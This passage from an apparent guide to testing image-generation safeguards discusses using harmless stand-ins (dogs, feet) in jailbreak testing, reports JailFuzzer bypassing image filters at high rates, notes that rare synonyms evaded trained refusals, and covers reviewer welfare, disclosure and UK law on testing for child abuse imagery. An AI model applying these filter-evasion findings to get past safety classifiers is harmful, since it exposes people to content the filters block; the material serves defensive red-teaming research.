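Researchers can run thousands of attacks without producing disturbing pictures by using a harmless stand-in, such as a filter that blocks dogs and cats. Dong and colleagues tested JailFuzzer with the dog-and-cat filter and prompts that SneakyPrompt had introduced. JailFuzzer bypassed this filter for 94% to 97% of prompts, depending on the image model. It bypassed the ordinary image filters in the same study for 100% of prompts, so the stand-in gave a reasonable idea of how JailFuzzer would perform against them.

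Dong and colleagues avoided using GPT-4 and other stronger models as attacking agents because their safeguards stop them from working on sensitive content. The same models would readily reword a request for a dog, so a test that uses dogs as a stand-in for sensitive content could show what a more capable attacker might do.

However, a stand-in such as dogs can't test safeguards that depend on the subject. Developers may remove sexual pictures from an image model's training data or train the model to avoid drawing them, but they do neither for dogs. A dog classifier's accuracy also reveals little about a violence classifier's. A provider could make the test more like its real system by replacing the written policy in its language-model checks with a ban on dogs and leaving everything else unchanged.

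*Modal Aphasia* (2025) trains the model itself to refuse, using feet as a stand-in for unsafe content. The trained models refused most requests that mentioned feet and never refused safe subjects. When the request used a rare expression for feet that the models had also learned, only one of them ever refused. Refusal rates varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a result from one model may not hold for another trained the same way.

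A stand-in is probably most useful for comparing the five conditions on a large scale, before a smaller test on forbidden content. This also limits what reviewers have to look at. An automatic judge can sort the pictures first, and reviewers can start with small or blurred versions and enlarge them only when necessary. If the pictures are too blurred, though, reviewers might miss the detail that makes one forbidden. Reviewers should be able to skip a subject or stop without giving a reason.

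*Question, Then Affirm* (2026), a study of safety failures in image generation, lists annotator exposure, potential misuse and responsible disclosure among the issues to consider before releasing prompts or pictures. Disclosure needs particular care with a stateless target, because anyone who reads a working prompt has the complete attack. A tester can send working prompts to the provider, allow time for a fix, and publish the success rates, judging rules and the harmless version of the test.

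### Testing for child abuse imagery

Some tests can be illegal no matter how carefully the tester handles the results. In the UK, it is a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images. This includes images made with AI, according to the government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026. A tester who requests such an image to check a filter could therefore commit an offence if the filter fails. A memorandum published by the UK Parliament explains that, as a result, developers can't identify when safeguards fail or verify that their changes work.

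Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The regulations may set conditions and fees for authorisation and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it. The defence can also cover offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material online.

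Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make the regulations, so it doesn't protect testers by itself. Before starting, a testing team would have to confirm that regulations are in force and that it holds an authorisation covering the planned work. The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying image generators designed or adapted to produce child abuse images. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

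Testers without authorisation should leave this subject out and say so. They also need to agree beforehand with a lawyer on what to do if another test unexpectedly produces an illegal picture. A provider can check part of its own system by running the input filter with the generator disconnected, so that no picture can result. This leaves the output filter untested, and the provider would still need legal advice on the prompts.

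Independent evidence about the output filters is therefore likely to remain scarce. *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, reports that fewer than five classifiers for detecting child abuse images are commercially available. It argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses when the underlying data is illegal to possess. OpenAI now lists a model card for its own classifier, but outside researchers can't ordinarily assemble the images they would need to test such a classifier.
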